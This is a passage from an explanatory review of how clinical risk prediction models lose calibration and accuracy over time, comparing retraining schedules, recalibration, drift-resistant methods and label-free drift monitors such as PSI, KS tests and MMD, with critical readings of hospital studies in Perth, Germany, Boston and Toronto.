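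| | Fixed model, 2016–2017 | Fixed model, 2018–2023 | Retrained half-yearly | Retrained quarterly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Brier loss | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Daily bed error | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

The fixed model's AUROC rose, but on the same later visits it was 0.018 lower than that of the model retrained every six months. The gap widened most after the third quarter of 2020. The worst quarter was the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19.

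Some of the 0.018 gain may come from the retrained models having more data, not just newer data. By the start of 2023 they could train on 511,577 visits, almost four times as many as the fixed model. Retraining on the same number of visits as the fixed model, but using recent ones, would have shown how much of the gain came from recency.

Bed error matters most for the model's intended use, telling managers how many beds they will need. The researchers added up the predicted risks of each day's patients, compared the total with the number actually admitted, and averaged the differences over each quarter. The starting value of 0.04 only makes sense if days with too many predicted admissions cancelled days with too few. It can't be the typical miss on a single day, because with about 183 visits a day and a Brier loss of 0.129, chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated model miss by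 about four beds on a typical day. If so, the rise to 7.42 means that the errors had stopped cancelling, and at about 208 visits a day, the average predicted risk was wrong by about 3.6 percentage points.

Retraining removed a little under half of this error. The abstract swaps the two retraining results, but the results section and its table both give 4.02 for half-yearly and 4.48 for quarterly retraining. The two models had learned from the same visits in the first and third quarters of each year, and the quarterly model had newer data only in the second and fourth. Using this pattern, the researchers estimated that the extra retraining made a change of −0.12 beds a day, with a 95% interval from −0.71 to 0.46, so the difference between the two results is not evidence that frequent retraining does harm.

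Neither schedule restored the original calibration, and the retrained models' bed error also grew over the six years. The researchers point out that they kept every past visit in the training data, so visits after a recent change would make up only a small part of it, even if the change was large.

### Did different patients cause the calibration loss?

The inputs changed after the training years. The mix of presenting complaints differed strongly from those years in all but one quarter, and from 2020 so did the time since a patient's last visit. A classifier trained to tell visits in 2016–2017 from later ones reached an AUROC of 0.701. According to the paper's abstract, "Covariate drift meaningfully degraded calibration", but these results measure only P(X), the distribution of the inputs. The study didn't test whether patients with the same inputs were still equally likely to be admitted,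 so we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from a change in the relationship between inputs and admission.

There are two reasons to doubt that a change in patient mix caused all of the fourfold increase in calibration error. First, such a change only exposes existing errors, so the model would need to have had large hidden errors in the groups that grew. Second, the patients' age and urgency don't explain the changes in the admission rate. Between 2018 and 2023 the average patient became 1.7 years older and slightly more urgent, which should mean more admissions. Yet the rate fell from 31.8% in 2018 to 28.1% in 2022, then rose to 32.5% in 2023. Changes in how readily the hospital admitted people could have caused these swings, but so could the new mix of complaints.

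The new mix of complaints could be a measurement change, because triage nurses choose complaints from a list and may have begun to use that list differently. Reweighting the 2016–2017 visits to match the later mix, then checking the fixed model's calibration on them, would have shown how much the mix alone could explain.

A companion study suggests that the relationships between predictors and admission did change, at least at another Perth hospital. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model combined boosted trees, neural networks and logistic regression, and also used the triage notes. Changes in how admission related to triage priority, presenting complaint, repeat visits and the part of the department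 where staff placed the child contributed most to the model's decline in performance.

The losses there were larger. Between 2019 and 2024, the fixed model's AUROC fell by 0.053, from 0.852 to 0.799, while that of a model retrained every week fell by 0.013, from 0.851 to 0.838. So about a quarter of the fixed model's decline would probably have happened even to an up-to-date model, and the rest came from the model being out of date. The fixed model's bed error, defined in this study as the average absolute daily error, rose from 2.73 to 10.6 beds because the model increasingly underpredicted admissions among higher-risk children. The weekly model's bed error fell from 2.47 to about 1.8.

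### Hospitals and outcomes with smaller losses

Some models' performance hardly changes for years. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) evaluated separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury trained at each of two German hospitals, a community hospital and a centre for heart disease and diabetes. It tested them on patients from 2018 to 2021 at the community hospital and from 2019 to 2021 at the specialist centre. None of the six models had a significant change in AUROC between any two years. The AUROC of the community hospital's kidney injury model, for example, was 0.905 in 2018 and 0.907 in 2021.

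Calibration was less steady. At the community hospital, delirium and sepsis predictions drifted away from the observed rates at higher predicted risks, and the specialist hospital's sepsis predictions did so slightly. Predictions of kidney injury did not drift in this way at either hospital. The researchers suspect the outcome labels are responsible, because they identified kidney injury from laboratory values but delirium and sepsis from discharge codes, which change with coding policy.

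The sepsis model would also have raised alerts for more patients at the community hospital, rising from 119 of every 1,000 in 2018 to 172 in 2021. The number who had sepsis stayed at about 17 per 1,000, so nearly all the additional alerts must have been false. Stays had become longer and records fuller, which the researchers think gave the model more opportunities to reach its alert threshold. The increase began before the pandemic, and the specialist hospital had no comparable increase.

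Cabanillas Silva and colleagues conclude that the models remained clinically useful, because they found no significant difference between years when they weighed correct alerts against false ones. This is reassuring about the models' overall value, although staff who answer 45% more sepsis alerts may find them less useful. The study also cannot rule out that the models had become outdated, because it did not compare them with retrained models. The Perth results show that a model's AUROC can hold steady or rise while a newer model does better.

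The insurance study by Ji and colleagues gives the best idea of how common staleness is, because it covers 242 outcomes. These were new diagnoses, abnormal laboratory results and medical procedures within the next three months, in data from more than 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each task (one outcome in one year), the researchers trained one logistic regression on that year's data and another on the previous year's, both with over 15,000 columns, and tested both on the current year. They counted a task as non-stationary if the newer model's AUROC was higher by more than 0.01 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

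By that standard, 98 of the 1,010 tasks (9.7%) were non-stationary. The pandemic year 2020 accounted for 62 of them. Of the 36 from earlier years, 32 were laboratory outcomes, and some of these reflected changes in recording. In 2018, for instance, many laboratories switched to a new formula for estimating kidney function and stored the result under a new name. A model trained to predict low values under the old name then seemed to fail. When the researchers merged the six versions of the outcome into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on the 2018 data, so the older model did not need retraining.

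Other cases were real changes in P(Y|X). In 2019, for example, the share of heart failure patients who received a specialist consultation in hospital within three months dropped from 7.5% to 1.8%. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had stopped paying for such consultations, and heart failure is more common among the people it covers.

The 9.7% figure probably understates the problem for a hospital that keeps a model for a decade. It measures only one year of ageing at a time, so slow drift can go undetected each year and still add up. It also excludes calibration.

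Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of tasks had at least one affected subgroup. This number needs more caution because their algorithm searched for patients for whom the old model had the larger error, and it could use the outcome to define the group. If the new model gives people with diabetes slightly higher risks than the old model did, for no good reason, it will still look better among those who go on to have the outcome. The researchers confirmed each subgroup on held-out patients, which protects against chance findings but not against this problem. A hospital also couldn't use such a subgroup to decide whose predictions to distrust, since it doesn't know the outcomes yet. The result does show that an average over all patients can hide large differences between groups.

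### Recalibrating and refitting

The simplest repair changes one number. Intercept recalibration adds the same constant, a, to the log-odds of every prediction:

new log-odds = a + old log-odds

One way to update a model is to add a constant, a, to its old log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk equals the observed rate in recent data. A second version also multiplies the old log-odds by a slope, b, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average. Refitting estimates every coefficient again or, for tree-based models, grows new trees.

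The two-group example shows what each repair can do. After the better treatment, the average prediction is 12.5% and the death rate 8.5%. An a of about −0.45 brings the average down to 8.5%, with these results:

| | Younger | Older | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True risk | 5% | 12% | | |
| Old prediction | 5% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.613 |
| After changing the intercept | 3.2% | 13.8% | 0.018 | 0.613 |
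| After changing intercept and slope | 5% | 12% | 0 | 0.613 |

Changing the intercept more than halves the calibration error, but it makes the younger group's previously correct prediction wrong. Adding a slope corrects the predictions for both groups here only because there are two groups and two numbers to adjust. In a model with 100 inputs, a treatment that helps only people with diabetes would leave errors that no single intercept and slope could remove. Neither adjustment changes how the model ranks patients (as long as the slope is positive), so neither can improve the AUROC.

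Recalibration appeals to small hospitals mainly because it needs much less data than refitting. However, Jenkins and colleagues cite a study in which a formal procedure for choosing between updates sometimes selected revising all the coefficients, even in small samples. They also describe a compromise for survival models, which is to estimate the effects of the inputs from all available years but set the baseline risk from recent ones. This corrects a common flaw in ordinary models. If an outcome becomes steadily more frequent over a five-year training period, an ordinary model is calibrated to the middle of that period, so it is already out of date when first used.

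Jenkins and colleagues argue for frequent updating without measuring the gains, but results from the children's hospital give a rough idea of what recalibration alone could achieve. Over the five years of tests, the fixed model's calibration intercept averaged 0.321, where zero is ideal. With a slope near 1, that means a prediction of 20% should have been about 26%. A new intercept would correct this with almost no effort. But the fixed model also trailed the weekly one by 0.039 AUROC in 2024, and recovering that requires new coefficients.

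### How often to retrain, and on which years

Ji and colleagues summarize a 2021 systematic review of 15 studies on preserving clinical models over time. The methods were refitting, updating with each new record, combining several models, and choosing between models. Retraining on a fixed schedule is the easiest of these to organize. Williams and colleagues tested ten schedules over five years in their children's hospital study, and the table gives seven of them.

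| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean absolute bed error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

The researchers recommend retraining at least monthly. They call monthly retraining "non-inferior" to weekly, but their test only found no significant difference (P = 0.34), which is weaker than showing that the two are equivalent. In practice, a gap of 0.16 beds a day would hardly matter. Computing time hardly matters either, since one round of retraining takes about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors. Checking and approving a new model every month is likely to cost a hospital more than the computing.

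Retraining every three years gave the same average AUROC as retraining weekly, but more than twice the bed error. The model still ranked children well but had mostly lost its calibration, so recalibrating between retrainings could probably have avoided much of the error. Bed error didn't rise steadily with the retraining interval. Retraining every three months (3.69 beds) did slightly worse than every six, and every two years (3.94) slightly better than every year. A schedule does well if a retraining happens to fall soon after a large change, which is the argument for retraining after a drift alarm instead of on a fixed schedule.

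The general emergency department found no benefit from retraining quarterly instead of half-yearly, while the children's hospital found that retraining every two months was significantly worse than retraining weekly. The general department did not test retraining more often than quarterly. Each new quarter also added little to its training data, which went back to 2016, so the quarterly and half-yearly models were bound to be similar.

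Whether to keep old records is a separate decision. Zhou and colleagues compared logistic regression models trained on all past data, on only the last four periods, and on a random sample of all past data the same size as the four-period set. The random sample separates the benefit of more records from the benefit of newer ones.

For most of the datasets, training on all past data was more reliable as the models aged than training only on a recent window. In the intensive care and liver transplant data, the advantage came from having more records, since the smaller random sample did about as well as the recent window. The exception was the national COVID-19 data, where the recent window did better at every model age, probably because the disease was changing quickly and 941,140 records were plenty for a model with few inputs.

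Training only on recent data can backfire, as it did with lung cancer. In 1988 the US registries began using a new scheme to record how far a cancer had spread, and AUROC rose sharply. In 2003 they dropped the new scheme's columns. Models trained only on recent years relied on those columns, and their AUROC collapsed. Models also trained on patients diagnosed before 1988 could use other columns and avoided the drop. Old records helped here because the data format again resembled an earlier one. When a hospital changes its record system permanently, old records can instead delay recovery, as they did in Boston after 2008.

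Zhou and colleagues also found that the best model on a random split was often not the best a few years later. Boosted trees and neural networks initially beat logistic regression on the lung cancer, colon cancer and national COVID-19 data. Logistic regression overtook them after about four years for lung cancer and after seven months for COVID-19. A hospital that knows it won't retrain its model may be safer choosing a simpler one.

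### Training a model to resist drift

Retraining requires recent outcomes, which can take a year or more to arrive, and someone must approve each new version. Several groups have therefore tried to build models that lose performance more slowly.

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. Its method, ADAPT, fits a separate regression model to each year. It then considers weighted averages of the yearly coefficients and discards any that predict poorly on a held-back part of the current year's data. Each remaining average represents a plausible future. ADAPT chooses the coefficients with the best worst-case performance across those futures. It needs only the coefficients from earlier years, so a hospital can use it without keeping or sharing old patient records.

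The researchers tested ADAPT on suicide attempts within a year of a visit, among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The period included the change to ICD-10 and the pandemic. They measured ageing as the share of a model's advantage over chance that it had lost:

ageing = (AUROC of a fresh model − AUROC of the old model) ÷ (AUROC of a fresh model − 0.5)

After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.57%, and a regression on pooled data from all past years had lost 5.14%. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.65%, the pooled regression 12.1%, and a regression trained on a single year more than 17%. A model with an initial AUROC of 0.85 would fall to about 0.823 with a 7.65% loss and to about 0.808 with a 12.1% loss. ADAPT also outperformed pooling at a second health system. On 2020 patients at Duke University, models trained in Boston on data up to various earlier years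 had an average AUROC of 0.800 with ADAPT and 0.771 with pooling.

The amount of performance a method loses over time can be misleading on its own. Maximin, an older worst-case method, lost only 5.16% in eight years, less than ADAPT, but mainly because it performed poorly from the start. When both methods were trained and tested on data from the same year, Maximin had an average AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.815 for ADAPT.

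Xiong and colleagues compared ADAPT with other methods by AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk but not whether the predicted risks are accurate. They trained on all the suicide attempts and 20 other patients for each one, which distorts predicted risks unless the analyst corrects them. In the Perth studies, calibration worsened most, so a hospital that needs accurate risks would have to test ADAPT's calibration separately. The researchers also acknowledge that a mixture of past years can't prepare a model for an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic.

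Another approach is to pretrain a neural network on whole patient histories, so that it learns to predict which codes will appear on a patient's next day of care. A simple model for each outcome then uses the network's summary of the patient. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that this makes predictions more robust over time. The benefit is mainly in ranking patients by risk. For some outcomes, including in-hospital death and 30-day readmission, such models have been less well calibrated in later years than a logistic regression on indicators of past codes.

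Tabular foundation models extend pretraining to tables of any kind. TabPFN, the best known, learns from millions of artificial tables. An analyst gives it a whole training table together with the new rows, and the model predicts the missing outcomes in one pass without adjusting its weights. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) adds drift to the artificial tables used in pretraining. A random network of causes and effects generates each table, and a second random network makes some of the links stronger or weaker over time. After pretraining on about 30 million such tables, the model can estimate from dated training rows how relationships are changing and project those changes forward.

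The abstract reports a large gain on later data, with an AUROC of 0.832 compared with 0.786 for the strongest competitor. Most of the gain comes from the eight artificial test datasets, where the AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.844. On the ten real datasets, which include US census data, it rose from 0.820 to 0.822, well within the margin of error. Calibration error on the real data fell from 0.083 to 0.062. That improvement would be useful in a clinical model, but the tests used small tables and weren't specifically medical. The original TabPFN was designed for at most 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical columns, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

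Newer foundation models can use much larger tables. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three of them against eight conventional methods on 142 datasets from many fields, some of which required predictions for a period after the training data. The foundation models did badly on these temporal datasets, but the temporal structure made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for table size. The foundation models did badly on large tables in general, and 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. Several of the researchers develop TabPFN or work for the company behind it, though the finding that their models do badly on large tables does not favor their product.

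That result means foundation models hold up over time about as well as conventional ones on tables of up to 100,000 rows. It doesn't show that they resist drift, since both kinds of model could be getting worse at the same rate. Large hospitals may still be better served by conventional models because their datasets can exceed that limit. Even the two-year training set from the Perth emergency department had more than 100,000 visits, and *Beyond IID* found that tuned tree-based models and conventional neural networks still did better at that scale.

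## Detecting changed inputs without knowing outcomes

Because outcomes may not be known for a year or more, a hospital often has only a model's inputs and predictions to monitor. Label-free monitoring compares recent inputs or predictions with a reference sample, usually the training data, and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a set amount.

Lenders also have to wait for outcomes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a business that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% and needs 12 months to find out whether about five of them default. Credit scoring has a standard measure of drift, which medical researchers now use too.

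### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) compares how common each category of a column is in the old and new data. For a continuous column such as age, the analyst first cuts the values into groups, often ten of equal size in the old data. If group j has share p_j in the old data and q_j in the new,

PSI = Σ (q_j − p_j) · ln(q_j ÷ p_j), summed over the groups.

No term can be negative, so a rise in one group never cancels a fall in another. In the example with two age groups, the mix moved from 70/30 to 50/50:

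- younger patients contribute (0.5 − 0.7) · ln(0.5 ÷ 0.7) = 0.067
- older patients contribute (0.5 − 0.3) · ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) = 0.102

The PSI is therefore about 0.17. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) quotes the usual industrial thresholds, under which a value below 0.10 is "little change", 0.10 to 0.25 is "moderate", and anything higher requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2 and calls the middle band "some minor change". The move to 50/50 falls in the middle band on both scales.

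The model became wrong only when the older group's true risk later fell, but the PSI stayed at 0.17 because the shares were still 50/50.

Ba objects that the thresholds have no statistical basis, because the PSI also depends on sample size. With r groups, n old patients, m new ones and no real change, PSI · nm/(n + m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom, which has an average of r − 1. With ten groups and a very large reference sample, chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of about 9/m. For 50 new patients that is 0.18, which already counts as "moderate". For 1,000 it is 0.009, and any value above 0.017 would be significant at the 5% level. A PSI of 0.05 could therefore easily be due to chance with 50 new patients, but would be strong evidence of a change with 1,000.

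Rare categories can make the PSI undefined or misleading. If a code is absent from the old data, as can happen when a hospital adopts a new coding system, p_j is zero and the PSI is undefined. Analysts then drop the term or merge categories. Ba instead recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays finite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single group can dominate the PSI and cause a false alarm.

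The opposite error, missing a harmful change, is easier to overlook. In the earlier diabetes example, the switch to ICD-10 moved 25 people in every 10,000 from one category to another, and the model then predicted a third too many admissions. The PSI for that change is 0.002, far below any threshold in use. With 10,000 people in each sample, the chi-squared version would detect the change, because the scaled value is about 11 and the 5% cut-off is 6.0.

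### Comparing values without groups

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test avoids the choice of groups. Let F(x) be the share of patients whose value is at or below x. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new versions of this curve:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|, over all values of x.

In the two-group example, D is 0.20. For large samples of sizes n and m, the difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about 1.36 · √((n + m)/(nm)), which is 0.19 for two samples of 100. The test gives a distance and a P value for each column.

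D is insensitive to changes among extreme values, which often matter most in medicine. Suppose the share of patients with a dangerously high lactate result doubles from 2% to 4%, while the other results keep their relative proportions. D is then 0.02, which would be statistically significant only with more than 9,000 patients in each sample. The test also requires ordered values, so it doesn't suit a column such as presenting complaint.

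The PSI and the KS test usually examine one column at a time. If patients with diabetes used to be mostly old and are now mostly young, but the overall shares of older patients and of patients with diabetes have not changed, neither column will show any change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the columns together. It starts from a kernel, a function k that scores the similarity of two patients from 1 for identical records down towards 0 for very different ones. The usual choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two rows and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Then

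MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(old, new).

If old and new patients come from the same distribution, they are as similar to each other as they are among themselves, and the result is zero. In the two-group example, with age group coded as 0 or 1 and σ = 1, the result is 0.835 + 0.803 − 2 · 0.803, or about 0.031.

MMD has no natural scale, so analysts usually judge it with a permutation test. They pool the two samples, shuffle the patients into two random groups of the original sizes, and recalculate MMD, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. The P value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the one observed.

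MMD doesn't identify which column changed, and it can miss a large change in one column among many. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested drift detectors on census data with 14 columns, adding up to 20 years to people's ages and changing nothing else. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days, while MMD with its default kernel raised almost none. One reason may be that the census table has a column of survey weights that run into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh lists no rescaling. Without rescaling, the weights would almost entirely determine the distances between rows. In a hospital table, platelet counts could similarly hide a change in potassium results.

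### Telling old records from new, and rebuilding them

Another method trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. The analyst labels old records 0 and new records 1, and calculates the classifier's AUROC on records held back from training. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier distinguished old from new records no better than chance. In the two-group example, the best possible classifier predicts "new" for older patients. In a random pair of one new and one old record, the new record belongs to an older patient and the old record to a younger patient 35% of the time. Both patients are in the same age group 50% of the time, and these ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

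A classifier trained to tell two periods apart can find changes in combinations of columns, and its most important features can help locate them. But it will also use whatever separates the periods most easily. When the Boston hospital changed its record system, heart rate moved from one item number to another. A classifier could have reached an AUROC near 1 from that alone, whether or not the patients had changed. A drastic change in only 1% of patients, however, would barely move the AUROC.

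Principal component analysis (PCA) offers a way to check whether columns still relate to each other as before. It finds the few directions in the old data along which patients vary most. The analyst describes each new patient by their position along those directions only, rebuilds the full row from that description, and measures the loss:

reconstruction error = ‖x − x̂‖², where x̂ is the rebuilt row.

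If two measurements, such as related blood tests, have a correlation of 0.9 and are each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, one component captures most of the variation and the average reconstruction error is 0.1. If a new device reads one of them a standard deviation too high, the average error rises to 0.6. If both rise by one standard deviation because patients are sicker, it stays at 0.1, since the rows still fit the old pattern. A constant reconstruction error therefore does not show that the patient mix is constant. For this reason, Williams and colleagues were right to use it in Perth alongside the PSI and a classifier, all three of which indicated changed inputs.

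### Testing the model's own predictions

A hospital can also run data from old and new patients through the model and apply any of these tests to the two sets of predictions. This gives more weight to the inputs the model relies on and replaces dozens of tests with one. The approach is called black box shift detection or black box shift estimation (BBSE) because it uses the model's predictions without examining how the model works inside.

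Strictly, the estimation step goes further and tries to work out the new outcome rate. Suppose the model flags a share s of new patients, and in the old data it flagged a share t of those who died and a share u of those who survived. Then

estimated death rate = (s − u) ÷ (t − u).

The formula assumes a strict prior shift, in which patients who die look the same as before and so do those who survive. If this assumption fails, the estimate can be badly wrong. In the two-group example, suppose the model flags everyone in the older group. It flagged 63.2% of deaths and 26.5% of survivors in the old data, and it now flags 50% of patients. The formula gives a death rate of 64%, but the true rate is 12.5%. Using predictions to detect a change is much safer than using them to estimate the new outcome rate.

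Monitoring only the average prediction is risky too. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, a change in one column can raise predicted risks while a change in another lowers them, leaving the average where it was. Even the full distribution of predictions can stay the same when something important has changed. In the earlier example, half of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% had diabetes and a higher true risk than the rest. If patients with diabetes become 80% of that group, the true rate rises but every prediction is still 10%, so a test on the predictions would miss the change. A PSI on the diabetes column within the group would be 0.42.

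The table applies the methods to the two-group example, comparing each stage with the start. It leaves out reconstruction error, which needs more than one column.

| | After the mix moves | After the older group's risk falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PSI, inputs or predictions | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| KS distance | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| MMD² (σ = 1) | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| AUROC of old-versus-new classifier | 0.60 | 0.60 |
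| Mean predicted risk | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Observed death rate | 12.5% | 8.5% |

Only the last row changes, and it is the only row that requires outcomes. The other statistics depend only on x and f(x), so if P(X) and the model stay the same, their distributions stay the same however much P(Y|X) changes. This is true of any test that uses only the inputs and the model, however sophisticated, including tests on attributions. Label-free monitoring can give only indirect evidence of a change in P(Y|X), and only if the inputs happen to change at the same time.

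### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested output monitoring on 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The model was a recurrent neural network with 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports. Every 24 hours, it estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks.

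To choose a detector, the researchers added artificial noise to the records or swapped features, then compared several ways of compressing the data and several statistical tests. The best combination applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's outputs. They used it to compare patient groups and time periods, and ran it daily on a rolling 14-day window because the average stay was just under two weeks.

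They knew in advance of several changes the detector ought to find. In February 2015, two hospitals replaced their troponin test with a high-sensitivity version, but the detector raised no alarm. It did respond to changes in the number of tests at a third hospital for BNP, a hormone the heart releases under strain, and D-dimer, a fragment of dissolving blood clots. The paper's dates for these changes are inconsistent. One sentence puts the BNP change in 2015 and the D-dimer change in 2018, but the monitoring periods in the next sentence put the drop in D-dimer testing in 2015–2016 and the drop in BNP testing in 2017–2019.

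It is unclear why the test on the model's outputs did not flag the troponin upgrade. The model may have made little use of troponin, in which case the upgrade did no harm. Or a positive result may have come to mean something different while the distribution of predictions barely changed, and a test on outputs cannot detect that. The paper doesn't report the model's performance after the upgrade, so either explanation is possible.

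Comparing the whole pandemic period with earlier years showed no significant shift, but the rolling windows showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. A comparison over many months can miss a change that lasts a few weeks. Shorter windows avoid this but contain fewer patients.

The detector also responded to differences between hospitals, but only in one direction. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but moving models from community to academic hospitals raised an alarm and lowered the AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over. MMD is symmetric, so the order of the samples cannot explain this. The difference probably arose because each direction used a different model, and the two models summarized the same patients differently. Fine-tuning a model on data from the hospital where it would be used improved performance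 at six of the seven sites.

#### How much harm the alarms signalled

The researchers later used outcomes to measure the harm. After the BNP and D-dimer changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. After the BNP change, it also fell by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system and 0.23 for mental and neurodevelopmental disorders. After the D-dimer change, it fell by 0.16 for digestive disease, 0.11 for cancers and 0.09 for circulatory disease.

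These losses are large but less certain than they look. The reported standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.06 come from training the model five times with different random starting weights, so they don't reflect how few patients some groups contained. The researchers also report losses in the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures the share of flagged patients who die at each level of sensitivity. That measure falls when deaths become rarer, even if the model ranks patients as well as before, and some of the alarms coincided with changes in the death rate.

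There is also no proof that the drop in D-dimer testing caused the losses. Doctors who order fewer of these tests are probably choosing their patients differently, so a missing result may now mean something different. But other things may have changed at that hospital in the same months.

#### Updating the model after an alarm

In a simulation running from March 2019 to August 2020, the researchers then updated the model when the detector raised an alarm. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The best settings were a 120-day updating interval, training data from the previous 60 days, an alarm threshold of P < 0.01 and a test sample of 1,000 admissions. Training for too long made the model lose what it had learned from earlier patients. Using every admission was better than using only those the model had predicted correctly or flagged as high risk.

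The paper reports that, during the pandemic, alarm-triggered updating raised the AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model (P = 0.007). This figure is almost certainly a misprint or a different quantity. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the locked model's would have been at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Yet the model's AUROC on patients from 2019–2020 was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups the researchers discuss. It is plausible that updating improved the AUROC, but the reported size of the gain is unusable. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best settings on the same 18 months they used to measure the gain, which would exaggerate it.

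The detector works without outcomes, so it can help a hospital notice a change sooner. Updating the model still requires outcomes, so the hospital has to wait until enough patients have died or been discharged.

### Small samples, repeated tests and winter

The Toronto study averaged only about 500 new patients per fortnight across all seven hospitals, or some 75 per hospital, which is too few for many tests. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) raised the share of men in a set of chest X-rays and ran MMD on a combination of the images and the model's outputs. With 4,000 images, they needed a 40% increase before the P value fell below 0.05. With 500 images, it never fell below 0.1. Tables differ from images, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the Perth emergency department would need nearly three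 weeks to see 4,000 patients.

Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, because small samples trigger them by chance. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on the census data with no drift. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm. The alarm thresholds were 0.2 for the PSI, P < 0.05 for KS and MMD, and an AUROC of 0.6 for the classifier.

| People per day | PSI | KS | MMD | Classifier |
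| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The chi-squared formula explains the first row. With ten groups and 50 people, each column has a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so at least one of 14 columns almost certainly will.

The false alarm counts for KS and MMD look too low. A single test at the 5% level should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and at least one of 14 independent tests should raise one on about half the days. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it. The software may have already applied a correction. A hospital shouldn't expect uncorrected tests to raise so few false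 alarms.

With 91 inputs, as in Toronto, testing each at 5% would produce between four and five false alarms on average. The Bonferroni correction would require P < 0.00055 for each input, which makes small changes hard to detect. Ba prefers the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst ranks the P values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k at which the P value is at most k · 0.05/91, and flags the inputs up to that rank. This aims to keep false alarms to 5% of flagged inputs, so it is less strict when many inputs have changed.

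Applying either correction across columns does not account for repeating the test every day. One test a day at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year, and at 1%, the threshold that worked best in Toronto, about four. With rolling windows, these false alarms cluster, because two consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days of patients. A single unusual weekend may therefore cause five alarms in a row.

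Seasonal changes trigger alarms that are statistically correct but useless. Suppose 10% of patients in the training data had breathing problems, averaged across the whole year, but 18% do in a typical January. With 1,000 patients in January, the scaled PSI is about 54, against a cut-off of 3.8, so the alarm will sound every winter. The training data include many winters, so the model may still predict well in them. Comparing January with earlier Januaries removes this alarm but leaves a smaller reference sample. If the hospital compares each January only with the previous one, the change from a slow drift may always be too small to detect.

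Singh warns of alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Very large samples make this worse, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest judging the size of the change instead of its P value, for instance by how much the old and new distributions overlap. In the two-group example, the overlap is 50% + 30% = 80%, which a ward manager can understand, but it doesn't measure whether the model has become less accurate.

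### Detectable changes and harmful ones

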